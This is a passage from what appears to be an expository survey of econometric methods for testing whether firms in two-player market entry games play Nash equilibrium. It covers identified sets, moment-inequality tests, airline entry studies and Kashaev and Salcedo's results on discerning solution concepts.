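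The failure depends on the value of α. If α1 = α2 = −0.48, entry is dominant for both firms when both monopoly profits exceed 0.48, which happens in 10 per cent of markets. Neither firm enters in 25 per cent, as before. The multiplicity region shrinks to 3.4 per cent of markets, and if it is split equally between the two pure equilibria, each firm is the only entrant in 32.5 per cent of markets. Pure Nash equilibrium then fits the data perfectly. A researcher who does not know α therefore cannot reject equilibrium with these data, and would conclude only that competition is milder than α = −1 implies.

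Even under pure equilibrium, the data do not determine both effects. α1 can take any value from −0.57 to −0.39 if α2 moves the opposite way, from −0.39 to −0.57, because a higher share of markets where one firm is sure to enter can offset a lower share for the other. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* shows that in a game of this kind the *identified set*, the set of parameter values that could have generated the observed frequencies, is an arc. Rationalizability allows a much wider range. If the two effects are equal, any value from −0.48 down to minus infinity fits the data.

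Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer found the same contrast in a simulation. They drew standard normal monopoly profits, set both α's to −0.5 and assumed pure Nash play, with only firm 2 entering in the multiplicity region. Both firms enter in 9.5 per cent of markets, neither in 25 per cent, firm 1 alone in 30.9 per cent and firm 2 alone in 34.6 per cent. A researcher who assumes pure equilibrium obtains a small set of effects near the true ones. With independent profits, this set is an arc from (−0.5, −0.5) to about (−0.68, −0.30). A researcher who assumes only level-1 rationality obtains upper limits for the α's but no lower ones, so the effects could be arbitrarily large and negative.

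The second round of deletion narrows this a little. Level-1 rationality permits α1 = −0.84 and α2 = −3 in the simulated data. With those effects, entry is dominant for firm 1 in a fifth of markets, and firm 2 would almost always stay out of those markets if it expected firm 1 to enter. Firm 1 would then be alone in at least 35 per cent of markets, compared with 30.9 per cent in the data, so the second round rules out these values.

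### Correlated profits

The calculations so far assume that the two monopoly profits are independent and average zero. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) studies an entry game without these assumptions. It has six unknowns: two average profits, two competition effects, the correlation between the firms' profits and a selection probability. The data supply only three independent numbers, since the four frequencies add up to one.

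The example data show how much the correlation matters. Each row of the table gives payoffs at which pure Nash equilibrium reproduces the data exactly. The last two columns show what would happen in markets where both firms' profits were 0.5 standard deviations higher.

| Correlation of t1 and t2 | Average t1 and t2 | α1 and α2 | Neither enters after the rise | Both enter after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
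| −0.51 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.095 | 0.259 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.99 | 0.110 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −1.96 | 0.120 | 0.217 |

These data could have come from firms that have no effect on each other, if markets that suit one tend not to suit the other, or from firms that greatly reduce each other's profits, if the same markets suit both. With a correlation of 0.5, equilibrium fits the data at about α = −1, the value at which it seemed to fail. The earlier test therefore rejected only the joint hypothesis of equilibrium, independence and zero average profits.

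Forecasts vary less than the estimates of α. If a subsidy raised both firms' profits by 0.5, the share of markets without any firm would fall from 25 per cent to between 7 and 12 per cent. For a researcher who assumed only rationalizability, the share could be anything from 9.5 to 24.2 per cent, even if they knew that the profits were independent with an average of zero and that both α's were −1.

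### Leaving the distribution open

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show how to proceed without assuming normal profits. Let each t take one of K values, s1 to sK, and let p_ij be the probability that t1 = s_i and t2 = s_j. At each pair of values in the middle square, the four outcomes have the selection weights described earlier, with l_ij(1,1) as the share of markets that both firms enter. The frequency with which both firms enter is then

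P11 equals the sum of p_ij over pairs with s_i ≥ −α1 and s_j ≥ −α2, plus the sum of p_ij · l_ij(1,1) over the middle square.

The other three frequencies have the same form, with the two edge cells included for P10 and P01. Given the α's and p_ij's, the task is to find weights that make the four equations hold. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer write each equation's error as the difference between two non-negative numbers and minimize the sum of the eight numbers. This is a *linear program*, a problem of optimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. The parameters belong to the identified set exactly when the minimum is zero.

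In the example data at α1 = α2 = −1, with independent normal profits, the sum is zero when the weights are 0.64 on (1,1), 0.18 on each single entry and zero on (0,0). If weights are allowed only on the two pure equilibria, the smallest sum is 0.150, because the predicted probability of (1,1) is 0.075 below the data and those of the single entries are together 0.075 above it. To test Nash equilibrium with mixing, the researcher would place weights on the three equilibria instead of the four outcomes.

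If the researcher also leaves the p_ij's free, the sum is zero for every dataset and every pair of negative α's, provided some K values fall in each of the four dominance regions. The computer can put 10 per cent of markets where entry is dominant for both firms, 25 per cent where staying out is dominant for both, and the rest where only one firm can profit. This requires no selection weights, so equilibrium and rationalizability fit equally well. Any power to reject equilibrium must therefore come from restrictions on the payoffs.

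Kline and Tamer (2010), in *Bounds for Best Response Functions in Binary Games*, ask what one can still learn from the data in such a case. They study the probability that firm 1 would enter if a regulator required firm 2 to enter, and find that under weak assumptions the data can be completely uninformative about it. In the example, if a rival never raises a firm's profit and the firms play pure equilibria, this probability is between 10 per cent, the share of markets where both firms entered, and 42.5 per cent, the share where firm 1 entered.

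Mixed equilibria remove the lower limit. Suppose that t1 = t2 = 0.387 and α1 = α2 = −1 in every market, and that the firms mix in two thirds of the markets and play pure equilibria in the rest. Firms that mix each enter with probability 0.387, so both enter in 0.667 × 0.387² = 10 per cent of markets and neither enters in 0.667 × 0.613² = 25 per cent. These are the observed frequencies, even though no market could support two firms.

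### Markets that differ in observed ways

Researchers restrict payoffs mainly by comparing markets that differ in some measured feature, such as population. The competition effect and the distribution of unobserved profits must then fit several sets of frequencies at once. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer note that such variation also narrows what rationality alone allows.

Suppose the example data describe small markets, and both firms' profits are 0.5 higher in large markets. Both firms enter 15 per cent of the large markets, neither enters another 15 per cent, and each enters alone in 35 per cent. Under pure equilibrium between competitors, a market has no entrant only if both monopoly profits are negative, so α does not affect how often this happens. If profits are jointly normal with the same spread in both groups, and 25 per cent of small markets have no entrant, then at most 12.0 per cent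 of large markets can have none. This limit holds for every correlation and every pair of average profits, and is reached when the correlation is perfect. The observed 15 per cent therefore contradicts pure equilibrium at every parameter value.

Rationalizability passes the test in both groups when α1 = α2 = −1 and profits are independent and average zero in the small markets. At those values, the share of large markets with no firm and the share with both firms can each be anywhere between 9.5 and 24.2 per cent.

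Equilibrium can still fit the frequencies if the firms sometimes mix, so it would be too quick to conclude that they do not play equilibria. Suppose the two firms have identical monopoly profits in each market, averaging 0.8 in small markets and 1.3 in large ones, and α1 = α2 = −2.5. Suitably chosen mixed equilibria in just under a fifth of the markets in each group then reproduce both sets of frequencies. Mixing does not help if profits are independent and average zero, because it leaves fewer than 13 per cent of large markets empty.

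The conclusion also depends on the size of the advantage. If large markets were better by 0.3 instead of 0.5, and rivals hurt each other slightly more there, pure equilibrium would fit both groups for some correlation. A researcher who overestimated the effect of population would then reject equilibrium because of an error in the profit function. A rejection could also come from assuming normality, since different tails would change the limit of 12.0 per cent. Li's method drops normality and restricts only certain averages of the unobserved profit shocks, but fewer datasets can contradict equilibrium under these weaker restrictions. The test also assumes that the firms know each other's payoffs, which a later section relaxes.

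### Testing with a sample

Observed frequencies come from samples, so an inequality can fail by chance. In a *moment inequality* test, the researcher takes one candidate for the parameter values, measures how far the sample frequencies violate each inequality, and divides each violation by its standard error. The researcher rejects the candidate if the violations are larger than chance would explain. The candidates that are not rejected form a *confidence set*. If the model is right, this set contains the true parameters in, say, 95 per cent of samples, so an empty set is evidence against the model as a whole.

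With 1,000 small and 1,000 large markets, the estimated 15 per cent share of large markets that are empty has a standard error of 1.1 points. The limit of 12.0 per cent depends on the frequency in small markets, so it has its own standard error of 0.9 points. The gap of 3.0 points is 2.1 times their combined standard error of 1.4, which is moderate evidence against pure equilibrium. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher knew the limit exactly, because the gap would then be 2.6 standard errors.

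The test also depends on which inequalities the researcher checks. A set of conditions is *sharp* if only parameters that could have generated the data satisfy all of them. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011) warn in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions* that conditions that are not sharp can make a wrong model harder to detect, because other parameters also satisfy them.

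For theories that allow a set of definite outcomes at each payoff, Alfred Galichon and Marc Henry gave a sharp list of conditions in 2011, which *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) restates. For every set of outcomes, the observed frequency of the set must not exceed the probability that the theory allows at least one outcome in it. With four outcomes, there are 14 subsets to check. The level-1 example above violates the condition for one of them, because firm 1 stayed out of 89 per cent of markets although staying out was undominated in only 84.1 per cent. With ten firms there are 1,024 outcomes and far too many subsets to check, so researchers look for a smaller list that implies the rest. Rationalizability in the two-player game needs only the four inequalities at the start of this section.

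Mixed equilibria need a different method because the theory then allows a set of probability distributions over outcomes at each payoff, rather than a set of outcomes. Beresteanu and colleagues give each outcome a numerical score and find the highest average score that any selection of equilibria could produce. The parameters pass if, for every choice of scores, the average score in the data does not exceed this maximum. The method also covers correlated equilibrium and level-1 rationality. With pure equilibria only, it is equivalent to checking the subsets of outcomes, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* explains.

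Scores can reveal a contradiction that the upper limits miss. Let α1 = α2 = −1, with independent standard normal profits. Suppose both firms enter in 4.8 per cent of markets, neither enters in 25.2 per cent, and each enters alone in 35 per cent. Each frequency lies within its Nash limits in the first table. But P11 can reach 4.8 per cent only if the firms mix in nearly all markets with multiple equilibria, and P00 would then be about 28 per cent, not 25.2 per cent.

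I score a market 1 if both firms enter, −1 if neither does and 0 if only one does, so the average score is P11 − P00. Mixing raises this average only where t1 + t2 exceeds 1, so the highest average under Nash equilibrium is −0.210, reached when the firms mix there and nowhere else. The average in the data is −0.204, so Nash equilibrium cannot explain the data at these payoffs. However, the violation is tiny, and a test at the 5 per cent level would need more than 40,000 markets to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

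Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference*, reduce the comparison of scores to a single number. They restrict scores to lie between 0 and 1 and find the largest gap between the average score in the data and the highest average the theory allows. For the data in the first example, at α1 = α2 = −1, the gap is largest when (1,1) scores 1 and the other outcomes score 0. The average score is then 0.100 in the data and at most 0.050 under Nash equilibrium, so the gap is 0.050. Nash play could therefore match the data only if at least 5 per cent of markets had a different outcome. The gap is zero for parameters in the identified set.

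For the two-player entry game, Botosaru and colleagues prove that their method finds the same parameters as Beresteanu and colleagues' method, and that linear programs can approximate the number as closely as a researcher wants. They obtain critical values by resampling the data, and reject the model if they reject every candidate parameter value. The rejection rate for a correct model is then at most the nominal level in large samples. Such a test tends to be conservative, because it must reject each candidate separately.

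*Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters* (2025) gives a more direct test for models in which the unknowns enter linearly. It checks in one step whether any values of the unknowns satisfy all the inequalities. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's equations have this form if the researcher fixes the α's and treats each product p_ij · l_ij as a single unknown.

### Airlines and other entry studies

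Applied studies of entry have mostly used these methods to estimate profits, assuming equilibrium rather than testing it. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, treat each trip between two airports as a market and assume that carriers play a pure Nash equilibrium. They make no assumption about which equilibrium occurs and let the selection rule differ from market to market. The probability that one carrier serves a market alone then lies between the probability that this is the only equilibrium and the probability that it is one of the equilibria. They choose the parameters that bring these bounds closest to the observed frequencies.

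Earlier studies avoided the selection problem by counting entrants, which works with two competing firms. As Ciliberto and Tamer point out, with three firms the number of entrants can differ across equilibria. Suppose that a large airline earns 3 alone, 1 against one small airline and −1 against two, while a small airline earns 2 alone, 1 alongside the other small one and −1 if the large one is present. In one equilibrium only the large airline enters, and in another only the two small ones do.

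They find that American, Delta and United affect their competitors' profits differently from Southwest and the low-cost carriers, and that an airline hurts its rivals more when it serves more routes from the airport. They also find that the unobserved parts of different airlines' profits are correlated. In the example above, such correlation was enough to move the estimated competition effect from −0.48 to −1.96.

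Ciliberto and Tamer used their estimates to predict that airlines would serve more markets from Love Field in Dallas if the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from there, were repealed. Congress partly repealed the law in 2006, so the prediction can be compared with what happened. An increase in the number of markets served would be weak evidence of equilibrium, though, because lifting a restriction makes entry more profitable and should also attract rational firms that are badly informed about each other's plans.

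Chesher and Rosen's airline estimates, described earlier, suggest how much the equilibrium assumption could matter. Their estimated competition effect for airlines other than low-cost carriers is −1.37. If profits are normally distributed, the chance that those airlines are undecided on a route is at most 51 per cent. At most about half of the routes can therefore lie in the multiplicity region, where equilibrium and rationalizability differ.

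With more than two competitors, pure equilibrium can also fail to exist. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, describe a ring of firms in which each wants to enter only if the next one stays out. With three firms, if firm 1 enters, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters, and firm 1 should then have stayed out. Starting with firm 1 out also leads to a contradiction. They therefore allow mixed strategies when they forecast how air carriers' entry would respond to changes in profits or in the set of carriers. Their method also lets a researcher change the solution concept in the forecast to see how much a prediction depends on assuming equilibrium.

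Having many firms is less of an obstacle to computation than it used to be. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) handles simulated markets with up to 100 potential entrants. It summarizes the data with two simple regressions, one for the entry of big firms and one for the number of small entrants, and checks whether any selection among the pure equilibria could produce the same regression results. Like Ciliberto and Tamer's method, it assumes equilibrium. If a candidate parameter passes the check, equilibrium could explain the regressions, but the check doesn't test whether weaker theories could explain them too.

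## Whether equilibrium produced the data or only fits them

Data from firms that do not play equilibria can fit an equilibrium model perfectly, yet those firms may respond to a policy in the opposite way from firms that do play equilibria. Kashaev and Salcedo give an example and then work out what further information would rule this out.

### Two explanations of the same frequencies

In their example, firm i earns η − e_i if it enters alone and −e_i if its rival also enters. Both firms know η, e1 and e2, and the researcher knows none of them. In the earlier notation, t_i = η − e_i and α_i = −η. Entering is dominant for a firm when e_i is negative, staying out is dominant when e_i is above η, and neither action is dominant in between. Let e1 and e2 be independent standard normals.

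Suppose first that η = 1 and the firms are ambiguity-averse, so that neither enters when both are undecided. A market is then empty if both e's are above 1 or both lie between 0 and 1, which has probability 0.159² + 0.341² = 0.142. Both firms enter if both e's are negative, which has probability 0.25. By symmetry, each firm is alone in half of the remaining markets.

Now suppose that the firms play pure equilibria, and that the more profitable firm enters when either could. A market is then empty only if both e's exceed η, which has probability (1 − Φ(η))², where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This equals 0.142 when Φ(η) = 0.624, or η = 0.315. Both firms still enter with probability 0.25, because the condition for that does not involve η, and by symmetry each firm is again equally likely to be the only entrant.

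| | Ambiguity-averse firms, η = 1 | Pure equilibrium, η = 0.315 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Both enter | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Firm 1 alone | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Firm 2 alone | 0.304 | 0.304 |

No sample, however large, could distinguish the two columns. A researcher who assumed equilibrium when the firms were ambiguity-averse would estimate a competition effect less than a third of its true size.

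The match does not depend on the normal distribution, since Kashaev and Salcedo prove that a match exists for any η and any shock density that treats the two firms alike. Pure-equilibrium firms would leave fewer markets empty than the ambiguity-averse firms if they had the same η, and more if their η were zero. The share of empty markets changes continuously with η, so some value in between gives the same share.

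### A subsidy with opposite effects

Suppose a government wants more markets to have at least one firm, so it pays firm 1 a subsidy τ for entering any market that firm 2 does not enter. The subsidy raises t1 by τ but does not change firm 1's profit when firm 2 enters, so staying out is now dominant for firm 1 only if e1 exceeds η + τ.

Under pure equilibrium, a market is empty only if staying out is dominant for both firms, and the subsidy makes this less common for every value of η. At η = 0.315, a subsidy of 0.5 lowers the share of empty markets from 14.2 to 7.8 per cent.

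Under ambiguity aversion, markets where both firms are undecided are empty too, so the share is

(1 − Φ(η + τ)) · (1 − Φ(η)) + (Φ(η + τ) − 1/2) · (Φ(η) − 1/2).

Its derivative with respect to τ is φ(η + τ) · (2Φ(η) − 3/2), where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive whenever Φ(η) exceeds 3/4, or equivalently η exceeds 0.674. The condition does not depend on τ, so when it holds, a subsidy of any size increases the share of empty markets. At η = 1, a subsidy of 0.5 raises that share from 14.2 to 15.8 per cent.

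The subsidy matters only where e1 lies between η and η + τ, because there it makes firm 1 undecided instead of certain to stay out. If e2 is above 1, firm 2 stays out, so firm 1 now enters a market that used to be empty. If e2 is between 0 and 1, firm 2 used to enter because it knew that firm 1 would not. Now it can't be sure, so it stays out, and so does firm 1. The first case has probability 0.159 and the second 0.341, so the subsidy empties about two markets for every one it fills. (If e2 is negative, firm 2 enters in any case.)

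Kashaev and Salcedo show that a lump-sum subsidy for every entrant, which is more common than a subsidy for single entrants, can also backfire. Suppose that firms earn 0.5 on average when alone and −2 against a rival. If they are ambiguity-averse, paying every entrant 0.1 raises the share of empty markets from 54.2 to 56.1 per cent. Under pure equilibrium, such a payment could never empty a market that would otherwise have a firm.

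### What discernible means

Kashaev and Salcedo describe behaviour with a *distribution of play*, the probability of each outcome given the observed covariates and unobserved shocks. A solution concept determines which distributions of play are allowed at each value of the payoff parameters.

Consider a set of candidate explanations, each made up of payoff parameters and a distribution of play. A solution concept is *discernible* relative to this set if no candidate that obeys the concept produces the same outcome frequencies, at every value of the observed covariates, as a candidate that violates it. A discernible concept can therefore explain the data only if it generated them, and in that case no candidate that violates it can explain them. In the example, the two columns of the table are candidates with the same outcome frequencies, so neither pure equilibrium nor ambiguity aversion is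 discernible.

Discernibility therefore depends on how much the researcher assumes. Any concept would be discernible if it were the only candidate, but only because the researcher had assumed the answer.

### Recovering the payoffs and the play

Kashaev and Salcedo's main theorem gives conditions under which every solution concept that allows only rationalizable play is discernible. These include Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and strategic ambiguity aversion. For two players, write t_i = a_i + β_i · z_i − e_i, where z_i is an observed variable such as the distance from a market to airline i's network. The conditions are:

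- each player has such a variable, it affects only that player's payoff, and the pair (z1, z2) can take any values at all;
- the shocks e1 and e2 are normal with variance one, possibly correlated, and independent of z1 and z2;
- two markets with the same t1 and t2 have the same probabilities of each outcome, even if different combinations of z and e led to those payoffs;
- play is rationalizable.

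The third condition is the *exclusion restriction*. Other observed features of the market may affect play in any way, because the comparison is only between markets that share them.

The payoffs can be recovered from markets where one firm's choice is practically certain. When z1 is so unfavourable that firm 1 is practically certain to stay out, firm 2 can foresee this and enters when t2 is positive, which has probability Φ(a2 + β2 · z2). Applying the inverse of Φ to firm 2's entry rate in these markets gives a2 + β2 · z2, a straight line in z2 with slope β2 and intercept a2. In markets where firm 1 is practically certain to enter, the same calculation gives a line with intercept a2 + α2, so the difference between the intercepts is α2. Repeating the calculation with the firms' roles exchanged gives a1, β1 and α1.

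This step already separates the two explanations in the example. Where firm 1 is certain to stay out, firm 2 enters 84.1 per cent of markets if η = 1 and 62.4 per cent if η = 0.315.

The correlation ρ between the firms' shocks can be identified from the rate at which empty markets disappear as z1 improves. If firm 1 is just willing to enter a market that is extremely unattractive to it, its shock must be extremely favourable, and firm 2's shock is likely to be about ρ times as favourable. If firm 2's market is τ times as unattractive as firm 1's, firm 2 will almost certainly enter when τ is below ρ and almost certainly stay out when τ is above it. The rate therefore jumps at τ = ρ. The multiplicity region does not affect this, because its share of the relevant markets shrinks to zero at every τ other than ρ.

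**The distribution of play.** The researcher now knows how t1 and t2 are distributed in markets with given z1 and z2, but not their values in any one market. Each observed frequency is an average:

Pr(outcome | z) = the integral over all (t1, t2) of Pr(outcome | t1, t2) · density of (t1, t2) given z.

The exclusion restriction keeps the first factor the same at every z, so changing z only moves the centre of the average. If two distributions of play gave the same averages at every z, their difference would be a bounded function whose normal average is zero wherever the normal distribution is centred. Such a function must be zero except on a set of probability zero, a property statisticians call *bounded completeness*.

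A repeating pattern illustrates why normal shocks have this property. If the probability of some outcome rises and falls in waves as t1 increases, averaging over normal shocks flattens the waves but never removes them entirely. If e1 were instead uniform over an interval of length 1, waves of length 1 would average to the same number at every z1, and no data could reveal them.

The researcher now has one pair of payoff parameters and one distribution of play. At each point of the multiplicity region, the probabilities either lie in the Nash triangle for those payoffs or they do not. Any two explanations that fit the data equally well must be the same, so one can't obey Nash equilibrium while the other violates it.

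The working paper's closing section misstates the practical conclusion when it says that a concept's identified set is empty if and only if the concept generated the data. "Empty" should be "nonempty". Under the theorem's conditions, if Nash equilibrium fits the data at even one value of the parameters, then it generated the data.

In Kashaev and Salcedo's definition, "generated" refers to frequencies at given payoffs, not to the firms' reasoning. The mistaken firms in the first section's example therefore count as playing Nash, because they matched the mixed equilibrium's frequencies. But when payoffs vary, mistaken firms must match the equilibrium frequencies at every pair of payoffs to count as playing Nash. With α1 = α2 = −1, the ratio of (1,1) to (0,0) would have to be 0.06 to 0.56 at t = (0.2, 0.3) and 0.56 to 0.06 at t = (0.8, 0.7), and it would be a remarkable coincidence if mistakes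 followed the payoffs that closely.

The distribution of play alone is enough to forecast the effect of the lump-sum subsidy, which changes only t1 and t2. The subsidy to a single entrant also changes α1, from −1 to −1.5 in the example. To forecast its effect, the researcher also needs a solution concept that applies at the new α1, so it matters whether the old play was an equilibrium.

### Collusion and maxmin play

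The theorem takes rationalizability for granted, and the same extreme markets help to check it. Let D_i be the inverse of Φ at firm i's entry rate when its rival's covariate is extremely favourable, minus the same quantity when the rival's covariate is extremely unfavourable. (Kashaev and Salcedo call this statistic t_i, which would clash with the payoff.) Its value depends on how the firms behave:

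- Under rationalizability, D_i = α_i, as shown above.
- Under collusion, firm 1 joins a highly profitable firm 2 only if its profit t1 + α1 outweighs the loss of −α2 that it causes firm 2. This requires t1 + α1 + α2 to be positive, so D1 = α1 + α2. The same holds for D2.
- Under maxmin play, a firm looks only at its own worst case and ignores its rival's covariate, so D1 = D2 = 0.

The table shows entry rates for α1 = −1 and α2 = −0.6, in markets where the firm's own average monopoly profit is 0.5.

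| | Firm 1, rival out | Firm 1, rival in | D1 | Firm 2, rival out | Firm 2, rival in | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability | 0.691 | 0.309 | −1.0 | 0.691 | 0.460 | −0.6 |
| Collusion | 0.691 | 0.136 | −1.6 | 0.691 | 0.136 | −1.6 |
| Maxmin play | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0 |

If D1 and D2 differ, rationalizability is the only one of the three that fits. If they are equal, we can't tell from the statistics whether equilibrium produced the data without a further assumption, because rationalizable firms with α1 = α2 also produce equal values, and colluding firms with α1 = −α2 could produce a pair of zeros.

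Kashaev and Salcedo (2021), in *Discerning Solution Concepts for Discrete Games*, the journal version of the paper, state that they can discriminate between the three kinds of behaviour. The 2019 version offers two results for this. One assumes that α1 and α2 differ. The other drops that assumption and relies on recovering the distribution of play, which isn't enough. Suppose that colluding firms have α1 = α2 = −0.5. Both enter when both monopoly profits exceed 1, neither enters when both are negative, and otherwise the more profitable firm enters alone. Competing firms with α1 = α2 = −1 that play pure equilibria behave identically at every pair of monopoly profits, provided that the more profitable firm enters whenever either could enter alone in equilibrium. One therefore cannot tell from the data whether the firms are colluding or competing.

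Assuming that α1 and α2 differ is not enough to distinguish collusion from maxmin play, because the two can produce the same entry decisions when α1 = −α2. The total effect of joint entry is then zero, so each colluding firm enters whenever its own monopoly profit is positive. Maxmin firms also have one fixed threshold each, and a suitable choice of a1 and a2 makes these thresholds match those of the colluding firms. *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (Kashaev, 2018) gives a condition, α1² ≠ α2², that rules out both α1 = α2 and α1 = −α2.

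The main theorem does not have this weakness, because it assumes rationalizability and therefore excludes collusion and maxmin play from the start.

### When play depends on more than payoffs

Kashaev and Salcedo also prove that, without the exclusion restriction, Nash equilibrium is discernible only if the α's leave no multiplicity region, even when the researcher knows the a's, the β's, the α's and the distribution of the shocks.

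The proof replaces firms that play the mixed equilibrium throughout the multiplicity region with firms that use the average of the resulting outcome frequencies at every point of the region. With α1 = α2 = −1 and independent standard normal monopoly profits, the averages are 21.1 per cent for (1,1), 29.2 per cent for (0,0) and 24.8 per cent for each single entry. Both kinds of firm produce the same frequencies across all markets with the same covariates, but the second kind is not playing Nash. At t = (0.2, 0.3), these firms both enter in 21.1 per cent of cases, while equilibrium allows at most 6 per cent.

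The formula in the 2019 proof integrates the mixed-equilibrium frequencies over the region but does not divide by the region's probability, 0.117 here, so the resulting "probabilities" add up to 0.117 instead of 1. Dividing by 0.117 gives the averages above, and the rest of the proof then works.

To keep matching equilibrium, the substitute firms have to adjust their frequencies to the covariates. If z1 raises firm 1's average profit by 0.5, the average frequency of (1,1) rises from 21.1 to 23.0 per cent, so two markets with the same t1 and t2 would have different outcome probabilities depending on z1, which the exclusion restriction forbids. If the firms instead always use the first set of frequencies inside the region, their outcomes still fit equilibrium where monopoly profits average 0. But where both firms' monopoly profits average 1, they leave 5.9 per cent of markets empty, more than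 the 5.0 per cent that Nash equilibrium allows.

That gap is so small that a researcher who knew every payoff parameter exactly would need about 4,500 markets with those covariates to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level.

Kashaev and Salcedo's negative result does not apply to an ordinary laboratory experiment, though they suggest that it applies to laboratory experiments, where the payoff structure is known. The result assumes that the researcher knows how payoffs are distributed across games but not the payoffs in any one game. An experimenter who sets t1 and t2 sees how people play at each pair of values. The two kinds of firm would then be easy to tell apart. At t = (0.2, 0.3), both firms would enter in 6 per cent of plays under the mixed equilibrium and in 21.1 per cent under the average.

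The experimenter doesn't need many plays at the same payoffs. Suppose a computer draws a new pair of normally distributed payoffs for every play and the experimenter records them. Under the mixed equilibrium, both players enter in 6.0 per cent of plays in the part of the region where both monopoly profits are below 0.5, and in 54.0 per cent where both are above 0.5. Under the average play, both enter in 21.1 per cent of plays in each part. The negative result would apply if the experimenter didn't record the payoffs, or if subjects cared about things other than money and the experimenter knew only the distribution of those concerns.

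### How demanding the conditions are

No real covariate takes every possible value, so its range matters. With α1 = −1, firm 1 stays out of 99.9 per cent of markets whatever its rival does only if its average monopoly profit is −3.1 or lower, and it enters 99.9 per cent only if that average is at least 4.1. The covariate therefore has to move profit by about seven standard deviations of the part the researcher can't observe. Kashaev and Salcedo suggest the logarithm of the distance between a market and an airline's network, which falls without limit as the distance approaches zero. Kashaev warns about using logarithms of prices in this way, because the researcher then has to explain why a price close to zero should make profits extremely high or low. The same question arises for distance.

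The jump that reveals the correlation is even harder to observe. With ρ = 0.5, the quantity that should be 1 at τ = 0.4 and 0 at τ = 0.6 is still 0.88 and 0.12 in markets that are ten standard deviations too unattractive for firm 1. Firm 1's chance of entering such a market is less than one in a hundred billion trillion. The result shows that the data determine ρ in principle, but in practice a researcher would estimate it by fitting the normal model to ordinary markets.

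Bounded covariates are enough for part of the argument. Kashaev shows that, if the shocks are normal and the researcher knows their correlation and the slopes β1 and β2, the distribution of play over any small range of covariates determines it at all covariate values. The researcher can then proceed as if the unobserved part of the payoffs were visible. To find the slopes, the covariates need to be unbounded in only one direction, as income is. These results rely on exact normality instead of extreme data, and normality has to hold far beyond the observed range.

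Even under normal shocks, the fine detail of play is hard to recover. If the probability of an outcome rises and falls in waves two standard deviations long as t1 increases, averaging over the shock shrinks the waves to 0.7 per cent of their height. The multiplicity region is only one standard deviation wide when α = −1, so differences in play between its corners show up only faintly in the frequencies. Large differences, such as always staying out, are much easier to see.

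Normality is partly testable. When firm 1 is certain to stay out, firm 2's entry rate as a function of z2 traces out the distribution of its shock, so a researcher whose covariates vary widely enough can check whether that distribution is normal. Kashaev and Salcedo also prove a version of their theorem for other distributions, including the Gumbel distribution, which is common in models of consumer choice. That version still requires bounded completeness, restrictions on the tails and a particular form of dependence between the two shocks.

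Economic reasoning gives more cause to doubt the exclusion restriction than any other condition. If the airline with the nearer hub is the customary entrant on a route that could support either, distance affects play through both airlines' expectations and not only through payoffs. Kashaev and Salcedo suggest that a subsidy may similarly make the firm that receives it the natural choice when there are two equilibria. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* makes an assumption that implies the restriction. The highway contractors' tendency to play equilibria that maximize joint profits is consistent with the restriction, because joint profits depend only on payoffs.

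If custom of this sort just decides which of two competitors enters, only the estimates for (1,0) and (0,1) will be wrong. The probabilities of (1,1) and (0,0) still depend on payoffs alone, so the researcher can recover them correctly and will find that both are zero in the multiplicity region, as pure equilibrium requires. The problem is serious if the covariate affects how often firms make mistakes about each other. Airlines might, for instance, predict their rivals better on routes near their own hubs.

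A researcher can check the restriction if one firm has two excluded covariates, such as distance and local wages. Any two combinations of these covariates that give the firm the same average profit should produce the same outcome frequencies. Estimated probabilities of play below 0 or above 1 would also be a warning, though sampling error alone can produce them.

### Learning payoffs without learning about play

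Two related results by Brendan Kline relax some of these conditions but do not answer the same question. *Identification of complete information games* (Kline, 2015) gives conditions under which the data determine payoffs exactly, assuming only that players' actions are rationalizable and without choosing a family of distributions for the shocks. The result also covers games on networks, where players respond only to those they are connected to. It uses a covariate with unlimited range and an assumption about the medians of the shocks, and it allows the shocks to depend on the covariates.

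To discern equilibrium, the researcher needs to know the joint distribution of the shocks as well as the payoffs in this sense. The distribution is needed to work out how often each point of the multiplicity region occurs and to undo the averaging. Kashaev and Salcedo note that Kline's result determines the correlation between the shocks only if play is a pure equilibrium or the shocks are independent. They find the correlation under any rationalizable play, but they need stronger assumptions about the shape of the shocks' distribution.

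Kline (2016), in *The empirical content of games with bounded regressors*, allows covariates with a limited range but assumes pure Nash equilibrium. Under this assumption, when the firms are competitors, the share of empty markets equals the probability that both monopoly profits are negative. Differentiating this share once with respect to each firm's average profit gives the joint density of the shocks. If the density has a single highest point, the average profits at which it peaks identify the intercepts. Differentiating the share of markets with both firms in the same way gives a second peak, and the distance between the two peaks is the size of the competition effect.

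The method needs a lot of data to estimate the effects precisely. In a two-firm game, under assumptions Kline regards as realistic, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of markets, so halving it takes sixteen times as many markets. The method also relies on the theory that a test would be meant to check. If firms with α1 = α2 = −1 and independent normal shocks were ambiguity-averse, the peak for empty markets would be at −0.2 instead of 0, and the researcher would estimate −1.2 instead of −1.

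### Refuting pure equilibrium with a single covariate

Many datasets have nothing close to a covariate with unlimited range for each firm. Liao studies a case near the other extreme, in which the researcher sees only how many firms entered each market and a two-valued market feature that shifts only firm 1's profit. The shocks may have any continuous joint distribution that does not depend on this feature. Play follows either pure Nash equilibrium or the level-2 rationality of Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, which in this game is the same as rationalizability.

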